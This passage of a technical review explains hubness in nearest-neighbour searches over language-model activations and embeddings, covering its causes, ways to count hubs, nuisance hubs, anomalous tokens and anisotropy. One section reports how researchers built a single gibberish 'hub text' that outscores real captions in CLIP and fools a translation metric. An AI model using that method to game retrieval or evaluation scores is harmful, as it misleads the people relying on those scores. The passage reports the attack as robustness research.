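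Few vectors are short enough to benefit. About 180 of the 10,000 have a squared length at least two standard deviations below average, and about six are at least three below. Removing those six wouldn't eliminate hubs, because the next-shortest vectors would take many of their places in neighbour lists.

### Why the number of coordinates can mislead

Activations are not Gaussian, and their coordinates are not independent. If three underlying quantities determined all 4,096 coordinates of each activation vector, the vectors would occupy only a three-dimensional part of the space. The number of dimensions the data occupy is their **intrinsic dimension**.

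Radovanović and colleagues compared the two kinds of dimension on 50 real datasets, including medical measurements, gene expression and word counts from documents. The datasets had between 3 and 100,000 coordinates. With k = 10, the skewness ranged from −0.15 to 8.80. Its rank correlation was 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

The team then tested this more directly by shuffling the values within each coordinate. If the data were heights and weights, shuffling would keep the same values, but tall people would be no heavier on average than short people. Shuffling keeps the number of coordinates fixed and raises the intrinsic dimension to match it. If only the number of coordinates mattered, the skewness would stay about the same.

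| Dataset | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension | k-skewness | k-skewness after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 15,154 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Ozone levels | 72 | 12.9 | 2.25 | 4.44 |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 13.7 | 1.13 | 6.48 |
| Movie reviews | 11,885 | 55.0 | 8.80 | 7.25 |

The ozone data have far more skewed counts than the ovarian cancer data, even though they have less than a hundredth as many coordinates. Shuffling raised the skewness for most of the high-dimensional datasets, but not for the movie reviews.

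Compressing activations is therefore not an easy way to remove hubs. Radovanović and colleagues reduced three real datasets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained, then dropped suddenly. They interpret the drop as the point where the method starts to discard information that the distances depend on.

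Real data also tend to fall into groups, and a hub can be close to its own group's mean but far from the overall mean. For the spoken letters, the correlation between a point's count and its distance from the overall mean was −0.31, compared with −0.76 for its distance from the nearest group mean. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of groups that made this correlation strongest. But if the pattern holds for activations, a search could have one hub for cooking texts and another for legal ones. Such hubs would be harder to notice than "current" because each would appear only where it seemed roughly appropriate.

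### Density and edges as the cause

Low and colleagues (2013) attribute hubs to density gradients, which are changes in how tightly points are packed across the space, rather than to high dimension itself. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain the argument in *GICDM*. If the data are denser on one side of a point, most of its nearest neighbours will be on that side. Those neighbours tend to have their own neighbours further in the same direction, so appearances in neighbour lists accumulate where the density is highest.

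An edge has a similar effect, because the density drops to zero beyond it. A point beside the edge of a square has neighbours only along the edge or further in. Salvy and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points spread evenly over a square, where the counts are lower near the edges. In this account, dimension matters because more of the data lies near an edge in higher dimensions. In a square with sides of length 1, 19% of evenly spread points are within 0.05 of an edge. In a 20-dimensional cube with the same side length, 88% are that close to a face.

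For Gaussian data, both accounts predict hubs near the centre, but they describe the density there differently. Low and colleagues' argument puts hubs in the densest region, where density means probability per unit of volume. In the worked case, this is about 10¹⁶ times as high at a squared length of 227 as at 300. Radovanović and colleagues describe hubs as lying in regions of low density, because few points are near the centre. There is so little volume there that only about six points have a squared length as small as 227.

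The two accounts also agree about points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Distances still concentrate, but no point is more central than another and the density is the same everywhere, so neither account predicts hubs. Salvy and colleagues found none among 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions. Earlier, Radovanović and colleagues had found that hubs disappeared when they compared Gaussian points by cosine, which ignores length. High dimension alone therefore isn't enough to produce hubs, and the 2010 paper doesn't really say that it is.

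That paper also tests the effect of edges. It models points scattered evenly through unlimited space, with a cube drawn around some of them. In simulations with up to 10,000 points per cube, the chance that a point's nearest neighbour lay outside the cube approached 1 as the dimension grew. If the data end at the faces of the cube, nearly every point must have a different nearest neighbour inside it, and the central points are the most likely to be chosen.

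The accounts differ more in two other situations:

- **Few dimensions.** Density gradients should produce some unevenness even in a square. Closeness to the mean should matter little there, because dimension amplifies its effect. Both can be right, depending on the length of the lists. Salvy and colleagues used lists of 200, which reach far enough for many points to be affected by an edge. In the 2010 experiment with three dimensions and lists of five, closeness to the mean had almost no effect.
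- **Lopsided groups.** If a group has a dense core on one side and a long thin tail on the other, its mean lies between them. The density account predicts hubs towards the core, and the other account predicts them nearer the mean.

More data from the same source would not help much on either account. In theory, hubs disappear if the number of points keeps growing while the dimension stays fixed, because neighbours become so close that the density around each point is practically even. But in d dimensions, halving the distance to the neighbours takes about 2ᵈ times as many points, which is eight times as many in three dimensions and about 10⁹⁰ times as many in 300.

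The sphere is the most relevant case for searching activations, because cosine similarity in effect puts every vector on one. This removes the advantage of short vectors, but vectors can still crowd together in some directions. Salvy and colleagues found that placing real embeddings on a sphere did not eliminate their hubs. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) also notes that data without edges rarely occur in practice. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Centering addresses a shared mean, while differences in density call for scores that adjust to each vector's surroundings. It makes sense to check whether the search has hubs before choosing either.

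### Counting the hubs in a search

The count should use the same search that produces the explanations:

1. Collect activations of the kind that users will want to explain, from the same layer and from many different texts.
2. Search for the k nearest neighbours of each one, with the reference set and similarity function that the explanations use. If a query is itself in the reference set, leave out its match with itself.
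3. Count how many lists each reference vector appears in. Vectors that never appear get a zero.
4. Report the k-skewness, the largest count, the share of antihubs and the number of distinct labels returned.

Suppose ten queries search ten reference vectors with k = 1, and the counts are 7, 1, 1, 1 and six zeros. The mean is 1. The differences from the mean are 6, three zeros and six times −1, so the variance is (36 + 6) / 10 = 4.2 and the standard deviation is 2.05. The average cubed difference is (216 − 6) / 10 = 21, so the k-skewness is 21 / 2.05³, or about 2.4. Six of the ten vectors (60%) are antihubs, and the search returns at most four distinct labels. Some statistics programs correct skewness for small samples and would give 2.9.

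The skewness alone can mislead, as two other outcomes of the same search show:

| Counts | k-skewness | Largest count | Antihubs | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 and six zeros | 2.4 | 7 | 60% | 4 |
| 5, 5 and eight zeros | 1.5 | 5 | 80% | 2 |
| 10 and nine zeros | 2.7 | 10 | 90% | 1 |

The second search is worse than the first because it can give only two different explanations, but its skewness is lower. The third gives the same explanation for everything, but its skewness is only slightly higher than the first's.

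A fixed threshold for hubs has similar problems. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* uses the common rule that a hub's count must be more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the first search the threshold is 5.1, so the vector with seven appearances is a hub. In the second it is exactly 5, and neither of the two vectors that share all the queries exceeds it, because their own counts raise the standard deviation so much. *Hubness*, in the documentation for the neighbour-search program rnndescent, instead suggests that a largest count above 10k is a reason for concern. Such thresholds are better treated as prompts to look at the most frequent labels than as definitions of a hub.

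*A computational study on outliers in world music* compared 8,200 recordings using lists of 60 neighbours and found a skewness of 10.1. It also reports that 129 recordings each appeared in more than 1,000 lists, and that 41% appeared in none. These counts imply that fewer than 2% of the recordings took up at least a quarter of all the places in the lists, which the skewness alone would not have shown.

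*scikit-hubness* (2019) describes a Python package that measures and reduces hubness. When using any such program, one needs to check whether it includes each point in its own neighbour list. The rnndescent package does, so its smallest possible count is 1. In its example with 1,000 Gaussian points and k = 15, the largest count rose from 24 in two dimensions to 345 in 1,000 dimensions, and the number of points that appeared only in their own list rose from 1 to 221.

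### Choosing k and the number of queries

The most relevant k is the length of the list that users see. If they mostly read the first label, a count with k = 1 is worth adding, because a vector can appear in many lists of ten without ever coming first. Results for different values of k are not directly comparable. When k equals the size of the reference set, for example, every vector appears in every list and there are no hubs.

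The number of queries matters too, since even random choices produce uneven counts when there are few places to fill. With m queries and n reference vectors, the average count is mk / n. If each place went to a random vector, the skewness would be roughly 1 divided by the square root of that average. Here are three examples with k = 10 and 100,000 reference vectors:

| Queries | Average count | Skewness by chance | Antihubs by chance |
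|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.3 | less than 0.01% |

A skewness of 3 would therefore be unremarkable with 1,000 queries but a clear sign of hubs with 100,000. In the small example with ten queries, 60% of the vectors never appeared, compared with about 35% expected by chance.

For a very large reference set, the antihub share can become meaningless. LatentLens stores up to 4.3 million vectors. At that size, if 10,000 queries each return five vectors, they fill at most 50,000 places, so at least 98.8% of the vectors go unused even if the search works perfectly. The number of different words returned is more informative. It also catches a problem that counting vectors would miss, where one word could appear in almost every list while each of its 20 stored vectors has only a modest count.

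Finding the vectors with the largest counts takes far fewer queries. A vector that belongs in 1% of lists should appear about 10 times in 1,000 lists, with a standard error of about 3, so it stands out when the average count is 0.1. The queries should come from different texts. A thousand activations from one article about sailing could return "ship" hundreds of times because the article is about ships.

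### When queries and references differ

Most research on hubs looks for each point's nearest neighbours within the same dataset. Explanations usually compare activations with a different set of vectors, such as vocabulary vectors, and this can change which vectors become hubs. For instance, the count of 17,868 for a vector in OPT-6.7B comes from comparing vocabulary vectors with one another, so it doesn't show how often that vector would appear in explanations of activations.

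The score from the worked case, |z|² − 2 x·z, shows two ways the queries matter. The first is their spread relative to that of the reference vectors. If every coordinate of the reference vectors is halved and the queries stay the same, the standard deviation of |z|² falls to a quarter, from 24.5 to 6.1, but that of 2 x·z only halves, from 34.6 to 17.3. The ranking then depends more on the match with the query and less on the length of the reference vector. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) relies on a general version of this result by Shigeto and colleagues, who found that a smaller variance among the reference vectors weakens the advantage of central points. Swapping the roles of the two sets would have the opposite effect.

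The second is an offset shared by the queries. If every query is the sum of a constant vector c and something specific to it, then the score contains the term −2 c·z, which is the same for all queries. This term gives reference vectors that point along c an advantage for every query, even if they are far from the mean of the reference set. A test that uses only the reference vectors as queries would not detect this advantage, because its scores do not include c.

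### Counting in large collections

An exact count that compares every vector in a collection of n with every other takes about n² comparisons, or a trillion for a million vectors. Approximate search programs are faster but miss some neighbours, though this affects hub counts less than one might expect. In rnndescent's 1,000-dimensional example, the approximate search found 78% of the true neighbours, and its counts had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones. Its largest count was 406, compared with an exact value of 345. A single round of the algorithm found only 32% of the neighbours and gave a largest count of 212, which was enough to show that the data had hubs but not how strong they were.

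SamHub is a sampling method designed for this task. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, start from the observation that a vector in thousands of lists will also appear in many lists of a small sample. The method has two stages:

1. Pick s vectors at random, search the whole collection for their neighbours and count the appearances. Keep the s vectors with the highest counts as candidates.
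2. Let every vector in the collection search for its k nearest neighbours among the candidates only. The candidates with the highest counts are the estimated hubs.

Each stage needs about s × n comparisons, where s is the sample size. For k = 1, the required sample size is roughly 2 ln(n) / p, where p is the share of lists that contain the top hub. In a collection of 10,000, finding a hub that appears in 10% of lists requires a sample of about 184, and finding one that appears in 1% requires about 1,840. The method is therefore fastest for strong hubs, which are also the most important to find.

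In tests by Dong and colleagues, SamHub searched for the ten largest hubs with k = 10. On a dataset of 51,116 vectors with a skewness of 71, it found all ten in 0.25 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for an exact count. On a dataset of 31,420 vectors with a skewness of 30, it found 90% of them in 2.3 seconds, compared with 115. It did less well on data with weaker hubs. On a set of time series with a skewness of 2.5, it found only 70% even when it sampled a fifth of the data.

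The counts from the second stage tend to be too high. A candidate that belongs in a list always stays in it, but it can also take the place of a closer vector that didn't become a candidate. All vectors outside the candidate set get a count of zero, so the antihub share isn't usable either. Running a fresh random sample of queries against the full collection gives unbiased estimates for the vectors that look like hubs.

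SamHub also assumes that the queries and the reference set are the same collection. If the reference set is separate, the first stage can use a random sample of real activations as queries, and the second can compare a larger set of activations with the candidates. If only a few thousand activations need explaining, an exact search for all of them is simpler and gives counts that need no correction.

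## Which hubs in language models mislead

A high count identifies a hub, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong. "The" could appear in a third of all lists because it fits a third of the texts. A run of spaces could appear just as often because its vector is close to everything. Only the run of spaces is a **nuisance hub**, which a search returns because of the geometry even though its meaning is unrelated to the queries.

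Nielsen and colleagues found both harmless and nuisance hubs in the same five language models: Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. From each of three collections (Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and the general sample Pile10k), they took 50,000 passages ("contexts") of 20 words or punctuation marks, starting at random points. They represented each context by the last-layer activation at its final token, and counted a vector as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists of 10 nearest neighbours.

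They compared contexts with the vocabulary, using the model's own next-token probabilities, and then contexts with contexts and vocabulary vectors with vocabulary vectors. These are the k-skewness values, with the range over the three collections where contexts are involved:

| Model | Context–vocabulary, probability | Context–context, Euclidean | Context–context, cosine | Vocabulary–vocabulary, Euclidean | Vocabulary–vocabulary, cosine |
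|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 52.7–56.9 | 9.2–12.4 | 5.1–6.2 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| OLMo | 50.2–56.5 | 3.2–3.7 | 3.3–3.7 | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| OPT | 51.7–57.6 | 6.2–11.0 | 6.1–11.0 | 133.8 | 187.7 |
| Mistral | 40.9–45.0 | 7.4–43.3 | 70.7 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama | 86.9–90.5 | 3.7–5.6 | 3.1–3.9 | 120.0 | 51.8 |

The skewness does not indicate whether hubs are harmless. It is above 40 throughout the first column, where the hubs are mostly harmless, and often below 10 between contexts, where they are not.

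Mistral's value for contexts by cosine is probably a computing error. It is 70.69 on all three collections, exactly the value that would result if the same ten contexts filled all 50,000 lists, but the largest count in those searches was only 596.

### Predictions return frequent tokens

When the models predicted the next token, about 500 tokens in each vocabulary were hubs. Multiplying their number by their average count shows that they filled 65–83% of the places in the top-ten lists. The most frequent hub appeared in 23–39% of lists, depending on the model and the collection. The top hubs were almost the same everywhere: line breaks, commas, full stops, "the", "and" and "in".

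Llama's larger vocabulary can explain its higher skewness, which therefore doesn't show that Llama relies on such tokens more than the other models do. If a few hubs dominate the counts, skewness grows roughly with the square root of the vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary has more tokens that never appear. Llama has about 128,000 tokens, Pythia 50,000 and Mistral 32,000. Scaling Pythia's skewness on Pile10k (53.0) this way gives 85 for Llama and 42 for Mistral, close to the measured values of 86.9 and 42.3.

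Nielsen and colleagues give two reasons for calling these hubs benign. The first is that their counts follow word frequency. Among the hubs, a token's count had a rank correlation of between 0.63 and 0.79 with its frequency in the collection the contexts came from. The correlation was lower with frequencies from a different collection. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, it was 0.71 with frequencies from Pile10k and 0.25 with those from Bookcorpus. The model's predictions therefore adjust to the kind of text it is given.

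The second reason is that top predictions are more often correct when they are hubs. When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hubs did better in all 15 combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Pythia's overall accuracy was 37%, which implies that roughly four in five of its top predictions were hubs.

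This is good evidence about the first place in the list. It doesn't cover the other nine, since at most one of the ten tokens can actually come next. Frequent words are sensible guesses for those places too, but nobody has checked them one by one.

Pythia's training checkpoints show that hubs formed early and their correlation with frequency strengthened later. After 512 of 143,000 training steps, the skewness was already between 55 and 61. On Bookcorpus, the correlation with frequency rose from 0.39 at step 512 to 0.72 at the end of training. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the model may have a built-in tendency towards hubs and learns during training to put useful tokens in those positions. They don't yet know what causes the hubs.

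### The theorem about probabilities

Nielsen and colleagues also prove that these predictions avoid the concentration of distances. They define the probability distance between a context and a token as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the token. For a vocabulary of v tokens, the proof goes as follows:

1. Distances concentrate only if their variance, divided by the square of their mean, goes to zero as the dimension grows.
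2. The probabilities for a context add up to 1, so the average distance is always 1 − 1/v. The dimension doesn't affect it.
3. The variance is the average squared difference between a token's probability and 1/v. It can go to zero only if every token becomes equally likely in every context.

If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their distances (one minus the probability) are 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, whether the activation has 300 numbers or 4,096. A trained model prefers some tokens to others, so the condition for concentration fails. In the five models, the average distance from equal probabilities was between 0.35 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 for equal probabilities to nearly 1 for certainty about a single token.

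The proof is correct, but it gives little evidence about whether the hubs are harmless. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain dot product, even though the dot product ranks the tokens in the same order and so gives the same hubs.

The result also describes a limit and sets no minimum for the spread of distances. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the probability distances is at most about 0.45% of their mean, because nearly all tokens have a probability close to zero. That is less than the 4% for distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. Predictions differ from Gaussian points in that a few tokens are much closer than the rest.

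The absence of concentration does not rule out nuisance hubs either. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, the distances between vocabulary vectors reach down to zero, yet Euclidean searches among these vectors still return junk. The case that prediction hubs are harmless therefore depends on the frequencies and the accuracy.

### What this means for the logit lens

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the same ranking as the model's own prediction, so its lists contain the same hubs. If the list for a sailing text is "the", "a", "harbour", the first two entries may be there only because the model ranks common words highly for most texts. They are real predictions, so deleting them would misrepresent the model, but the reader learns very little about this text from them.

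A simple remedy is to print beside each token the percentage of all neighbour lists that include it. In "the (31%), a (24%), harbour (0.02%)", the low percentage shows that "harbour" is the entry specific to the activation. The percentages have to be computed from texts like the ones being explained, because the hubs change with the kind of text.

Nielsen and colleagues tested only final predictions, so applying these findings to earlier layers is an extrapolation. In a middle layer, a token could rank high merely because its vector is long or points along a direction that all activations share. To check, one can compare that layer's lists with the final predictions. If "the" is a hub at layer 12 and tends to be among the final predictions for the same texts, the model's habit of guessing that word is a plausible explanation. If a token appears in 60% of the lists at layer 12 but almost never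 in the final ones, geometry is the more likely cause.

### Hubs between contexts and between tokens

Searching contexts for similar contexts produced fewer hubs, and they filled a smaller share of the neighbour lists, 1–15% by Euclidean distance and 1–7% by cosine. But the matches were odd. One of OLMo's top hubs, a passage ending "but at least we can. The", was a neighbour of a text about traffic and another about an aviation podcast. Several of Mistral's top hubs are garbled text that reads like machine-generated spam.

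Nielsen and colleagues call these nuisance hubs because the passages have unrelated meanings. Their evidence is one hub per model and a few of the passages that return it, chosen as examples, so how often such matches are wrong remains unknown. Some matches may also be right in a different sense, because the model uses a passage's last activation to predict the next word. The podcast passage ends "you may not even know the", so much the same kind of word should come next as after OLMo's hub. The match may reflect this similarity, but it would still mislead anyone who reads it as a shared topic.

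The evidence is clearer for vocabulary vectors. The hubs include OPT's padding marker and its placeholder, "madeupword0000", as well as pieces of Russian words in Mistral and scraps of program code in Llama. OLMo's Euclidean hubs are the beginnings of longer words, such as "glimp", "supernat" and "taxp". None of these could be related to thousands of other tokens. Their counts also had no notable positive correlation with frequency. With cosine, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0, and OLMo had too few hubs to calculate one.

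By Euclidean distance, one vector in OPT appeared in 49,567 lists, nearly all of them. Cosine helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. The share of places filled by hubs fell from 67% to 8% in Pythia, from 57% to almost nothing in OLMo and from 63% to 23% in Llama. In OPT it fell from 70% to 17%, but the skewness rose from 134 to 188, so cosine would appear to have made OPT worse if judged by skewness alone.

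These hubs also develop during training. At step 512, Pythia had no hubs between contexts, and the skewness for vocabulary vectors compared by cosine was 0.39, close to what chance would produce. By the end of training it had risen to 15.6. The number of coordinates stayed the same throughout, so training must have created the hubs by rearranging the vectors.

### SolidGoldMagikarp and the centre of the vocabulary

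In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding such tokens by accident. They grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of related words and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They expected a typical member of the cluster but kept finding the same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which rarely even belonged to the cluster.

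Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the strange tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the mean of all 50,257 token vectors. In GPT-J, "SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the shortest vectors.

That is enough to explain the cluster result. Suppose every ordinary token is at distance 1 from the centroid, and the centre of a cluster is at distance 0.5. The average squared distance from the members to their own centre is then 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so a typical member is about 0.87 away. A token at the centroid is closer, at 0.5. It would stay closer than typical members until the cluster's centre was more than 0.71 from the centroid. Explaining an average of activations by its nearest neighbours carries the same risk, because averaging moves the query towards the centroid.

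The centroid account doesn't hold for every model. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) confirmed it for GPT-2 small and GPT-J but found the reverse in GPT-2 XL. In that model, the strange tokens are about 3.3 from the centroid, compared with an average of 1.8, and the closest tokens are ordinary ones such as "It" and "That". They also looked up nearest neighbours by cosine and noticed that the strange tokens appeared in the lists for almost any token. A reader pointed out that this was hubness. The observation is informal, and showing how strong the effect is in each model would require counting how often the strange tokens appear in these lists.

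Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that the tokens come from web pages, game logs and Reddit threads that helped to build the vocabulary but were largely missing from the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo) describes such under-trained tokens in various models, and *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) gives more recent examples. A token that rarely occurs in training is rarely the right prediction, so almost every training step moves its row of the unembedding matrix slightly away from the current activation, and all such rows drift in much the same direction. This would explain why they end up close together, but not whether they end up near the centroid or far from it.

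A hub under one score can be an antihub under another. *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* describes a test that used three million random query directions and recorded which GPT-J token had the highest dot product with each. Of the 133 strangest tokens, 85 never came first, compared with 510 of all 50,257. When random vectors replaced the tokens, each vector came first at least 16 times.

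If a vector is a weighted average of others, its dot product with any query is the same weighted average of theirs, so it can't be the highest. The test shows that a list of known hubs is valid only for the score that produced it. It may not describe GPT-J's own predictions, because the model has separate matrices for input and output, and real activations don't point in random directions.

### Blank matches in LatentLens

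Nuisance matches also occur when the reference set is made of activations from real text. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, rebuilt LatentLens for four vision-language models to compare it with their own method. A small share of the nearest neighbours were whitespace tokens, which had high cosine similarity to image patches but no content. Most of these were in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B.

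They solved this by searching for 32 neighbours and keeping the first five words that weren't blank. This takes little computation and works well for labels that are obviously empty, but it wouldn't filter out a hub labelled "background" or "scene". It may also make the method look better in tests, since only one of the five words has to fit and replacing a blank gives the method another chance.

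The filter also hides whether most of the blanks come from one stored vector or from hundreds that each contribute a few. Counting the blanks from each vector before filtering would show which. If one vector is responsible, deleting it would be enough. If hundreds are, the activations of blanks probably share a direction with those of image patches, which may make other labels appear too often as well.

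### One caption for every picture

CLIP is a model that places images and texts in the same space, so that a picture and its caption have a high cosine. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, set out to build a text that would be close to every picture. They worked in three stages:

1. They calculated the vector with the highest average cosine to a set of images. This is simply the mean of the image vectors after scaling each to length 1.
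2. They trained a model to turn CLIP vectors back into text, generated 4,096 candidates from the mean vector and kept the best.
3. They replaced one token at a time, keeping changes that raised the average score.

For one version of CLIP, the hub text was a 23-token string that begins "today color photo" and soon turns into gibberish. On a standard set of captioned photographs, it scored 0.842 on average, while the photographs' human-written captions scored 0.759. The score is 2.5 times the cosine, so the cosines were about 0.34 and 0.30. Deguchi and colleagues repeated this for ten models, with a separate hub text for each. The hub text scored higher than the human captions for all ten models on this dataset, and for five on a second dataset with less familiar objects.

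A hub with a higher average can still lose individual searches. To come first, it has to beat the caption that best suits the image, which is often a better match than the average caption. Adding the text to a collection of captions reduced the share of images with a correct caption in first place from 50.5% to 44.2%. In the worst of the five models tested this way, the share fell from 70.4% to 41.1%. Adding 1,000 copies left first place almost unchanged but pushed many correct captions out of the top 1,000, much as duplicate vectors crowd out other labels in an explanation.

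A deliberate search produced this text, so it shows how bad a hub can be but not how common such texts are. *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text* (2026), by the same team, reports a similar result for COMET, which scores translations. A single text scored better than the sentence-by-sentence output of a real translation model.

The first stage is the most relevant to explanations because it shows that the best possible hub under cosine points along the mean of the queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval (2024)* reports that in ImageBind, another model with a shared space, the centre of the text queries has an average cosine of 0.454 with the queries, compared with only 0.311 between images and their correct captions.

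If a large set of vectors is scaled to length 1, their average cosine with their mean direction is the square root of the average cosine between pairs. In ImageBind, the average cosine with the mean direction is 0.454, so the average between pairs is only 0.21. Activations in language models can be far more alike. The average between pairs is 0.86 in BLOOM-560M and 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, so a label pointing along the mean would have an average cosine with the activations of 0.93 in the first model and 0.995 in the second. A specific label would need an even higher cosine with an activation to rank first for it.

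### Predictions can be nuisance hubs too

Hubs can be harmful even when a model's own predictions produce them. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. Its image and text vectors occupy separate regions, and researchers often try to close this gap. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues studied a correction that shifts the two sets towards each other in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026). If g is the mean image vector minus the mean text vector, the correction subtracts αg from every image vector and adds αg to every text vector.

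Before any rescaling, this changes the score of a class with text vector t by −α g·t, plus terms that are the same for all classes. The change doesn't depend on the image, so some classes get a bonus for every image, just as a common offset favours certain reference vectors.

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets with α = 0.5, which makes the two means coincide. The rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of images assigned to it averaged 0.74, and the correlation between the bonus and the number of previously correct images wrongly reassigned to that class averaged 0.78. Mild correction often improved accuracy, but stronger correction concentrated predictions on a few classes and accuracy fell. For methods that close the gap through training, they found only a weaker association between concentration and errors, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

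In the language models, a frequent prediction was more likely to be right, whereas here the favoured classes gained images that belonged to other classes. A count of predictions alone would look much the same in both cases.

### Sorting the hubs in a search

Three checks are usually enough to sort the hubs:

1. **Read the hubs.** Sort the reference vectors by count and read the top 50 labels, with each one's share of lists. Padding markers, control characters and blanks are nuisance hubs unless the queries really contain them. Common words need the next two checks. So do passages of ordinary text.
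2. **Compare the counts with frequency.** For vocabulary labels, calculate the rank correlation between the hubs' counts and the tokens' frequencies in the query texts. Then repeat the search with a different kind of text. If the counts follow the frequencies of whichever texts supply the queries, the hubs depend at least partly on what the network is reading.
3. **Inspect the queries.** For each hub, draw 20 queries that return it and 20 that don't, mix them and have someone judge whether the label fits without knowing which is which. If it fits 15 of the first group and 4 of the second, the hub is informative. If it fits 5 and 4, it is a nuisance.

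The second check can go wrong for trivial reasons. Nielsen and colleagues found that some hubs had a frequency of zero in Bookcorpus. The corpus is all in lower case, so it never contains "The", which the models often predict. The correlation is also unreliable with only a few dozen hubs. A high correlation doesn't prove that a hub is harmless, since frequent tokens might have longer vectors, or vectors closer to the mean, and rank high for that reason.

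The third check deserves the most weight because it tests the match directly. The judge needs to know what the explanation is meant to show, since "the" can be a good prediction of the next token but is useless as a description of what the text is about. Next-token predictions can be checked against the text, so one can compare accuracy for hubs and other tokens without a human judge.

Some hubs will be only partly misleading. A label such as "law" might fit most of the legal texts that return it but also turn up for texts about sport or cooking. Deleting its vector would remove good explanations along with the bad ones. It is better to keep the vector and change the score so that the label is listed only when its vector is unusually close to the query.

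## Measuring uneven geometry and tracing its cause

Whether a label is unusually close to a query depends on how close the vectors usually are. In the invented network, two activations on different subjects had a cosine of 0.98 because every activation began with a 7. That 7 is a **common offset**, a non-zero mean vector that all activations of a layer share. Anisotropy can also take the form of a **dominant direction**, a direction or single coordinate that holds a large share of the total variance. The vectors are centred on the offset and vary most around it along the dominant directions. Many networks have both, and they distort neighbour lists differently.

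### How an offset reorders neighbours

An offset can change which neighbour ranks first because it affects some cosines more than others. For example, if a layer's activations have mean (10, 0), a query at (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.982 with candidate a at (10, 3) and 0.995 with candidate b at (11, 0), so b ranks first. Subtracting the mean moves the query to (0, 1), a to (0, 3) and b to (1, 0). The cosine is then 1 for a and 0 for b, so a ranks first.

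A smaller offset can have the same effect. If the mean were (m, 0) and everything else kept its position relative to the mean, b would rank first for any m above 1.73.

Subtracting the mean doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every point by the same amount. The query is 2.0 from a and 1.4 from b before and after the subtraction, so b is nearer either way. If the direction of a deviation from the mean represents a subject and its length represents how strongly the text is about that subject, then a is the better match, and only ranking by cosine after centering puts it first.

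With a long offset, raw cosine is in fact close to a Euclidean search. For two vectors that share a mean of length M, the cosine is approximately

1 − d² / (2M²)

where d is the distance between the vectors after removing their components along the mean. In the example, d is 2 for a and 1 for b, which gives 0.980 and 0.995. The ranking by raw cosine is then the ranking by d.

A mean far from zero brings back the advantage of central points under cosine. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared Gaussian points by cosine, but their points had a mean of zero. Adding 1,000 to the first coordinate of every point in the 300-dimensional example would make cosine rank the points almost exactly as Euclidean distance on the other 299 coordinates does, and the hubs would return.

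### How a dominant direction takes over

Subtracting the mean does not remove a dominant direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 20 near the start of a passage and −20 near the end, with a mean of zero, while the second coordinate represents sailing and the third represents tax law. The query (20, 1, 0) comes from the start of a sailing text. Its cosine similarity is 0.998 with (20, 0, 1), from the start of a tax-law text, and −0.995 with (−20, 1, 0), from the end of another sailing text. Euclidean distance ranks the two in the same order, with distances of 1.4 and 40. Under both measures, the nearest neighbour matches the query's position in the passage but not its subject.

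### Four measures on one matrix

A covariance matrix records how a set of vectors spreads around its mean. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates vary together. Here is one for activations with three coordinates:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **z** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total variance is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Since x and y usually rise and fall together, the data spread furthest along the diagonal between them. Principal component analysis finds this direction, which has a variance of 9, and two others at right angles to it with a variance of 1 each. If the data are bell-shaped, the common measures give these results for two positions of the mean:

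| Measure | Mean at (0, 0, 0) | Mean at (0, 0, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of random pairs | 0 | 0.99 |
| Variance share of the top coordinate | 45% | 45% |
| Variance share of the top component | 82% | 82% |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 2 | 2 |
| Components needed for 98% of the variance | 3 | 3 |
| IsoScore | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The **mean cosine** responds to the offset and does not detect uneven spread at all when the mean is zero. It would also be above 0.99 for an offset of 30 with equal variance in all directions.

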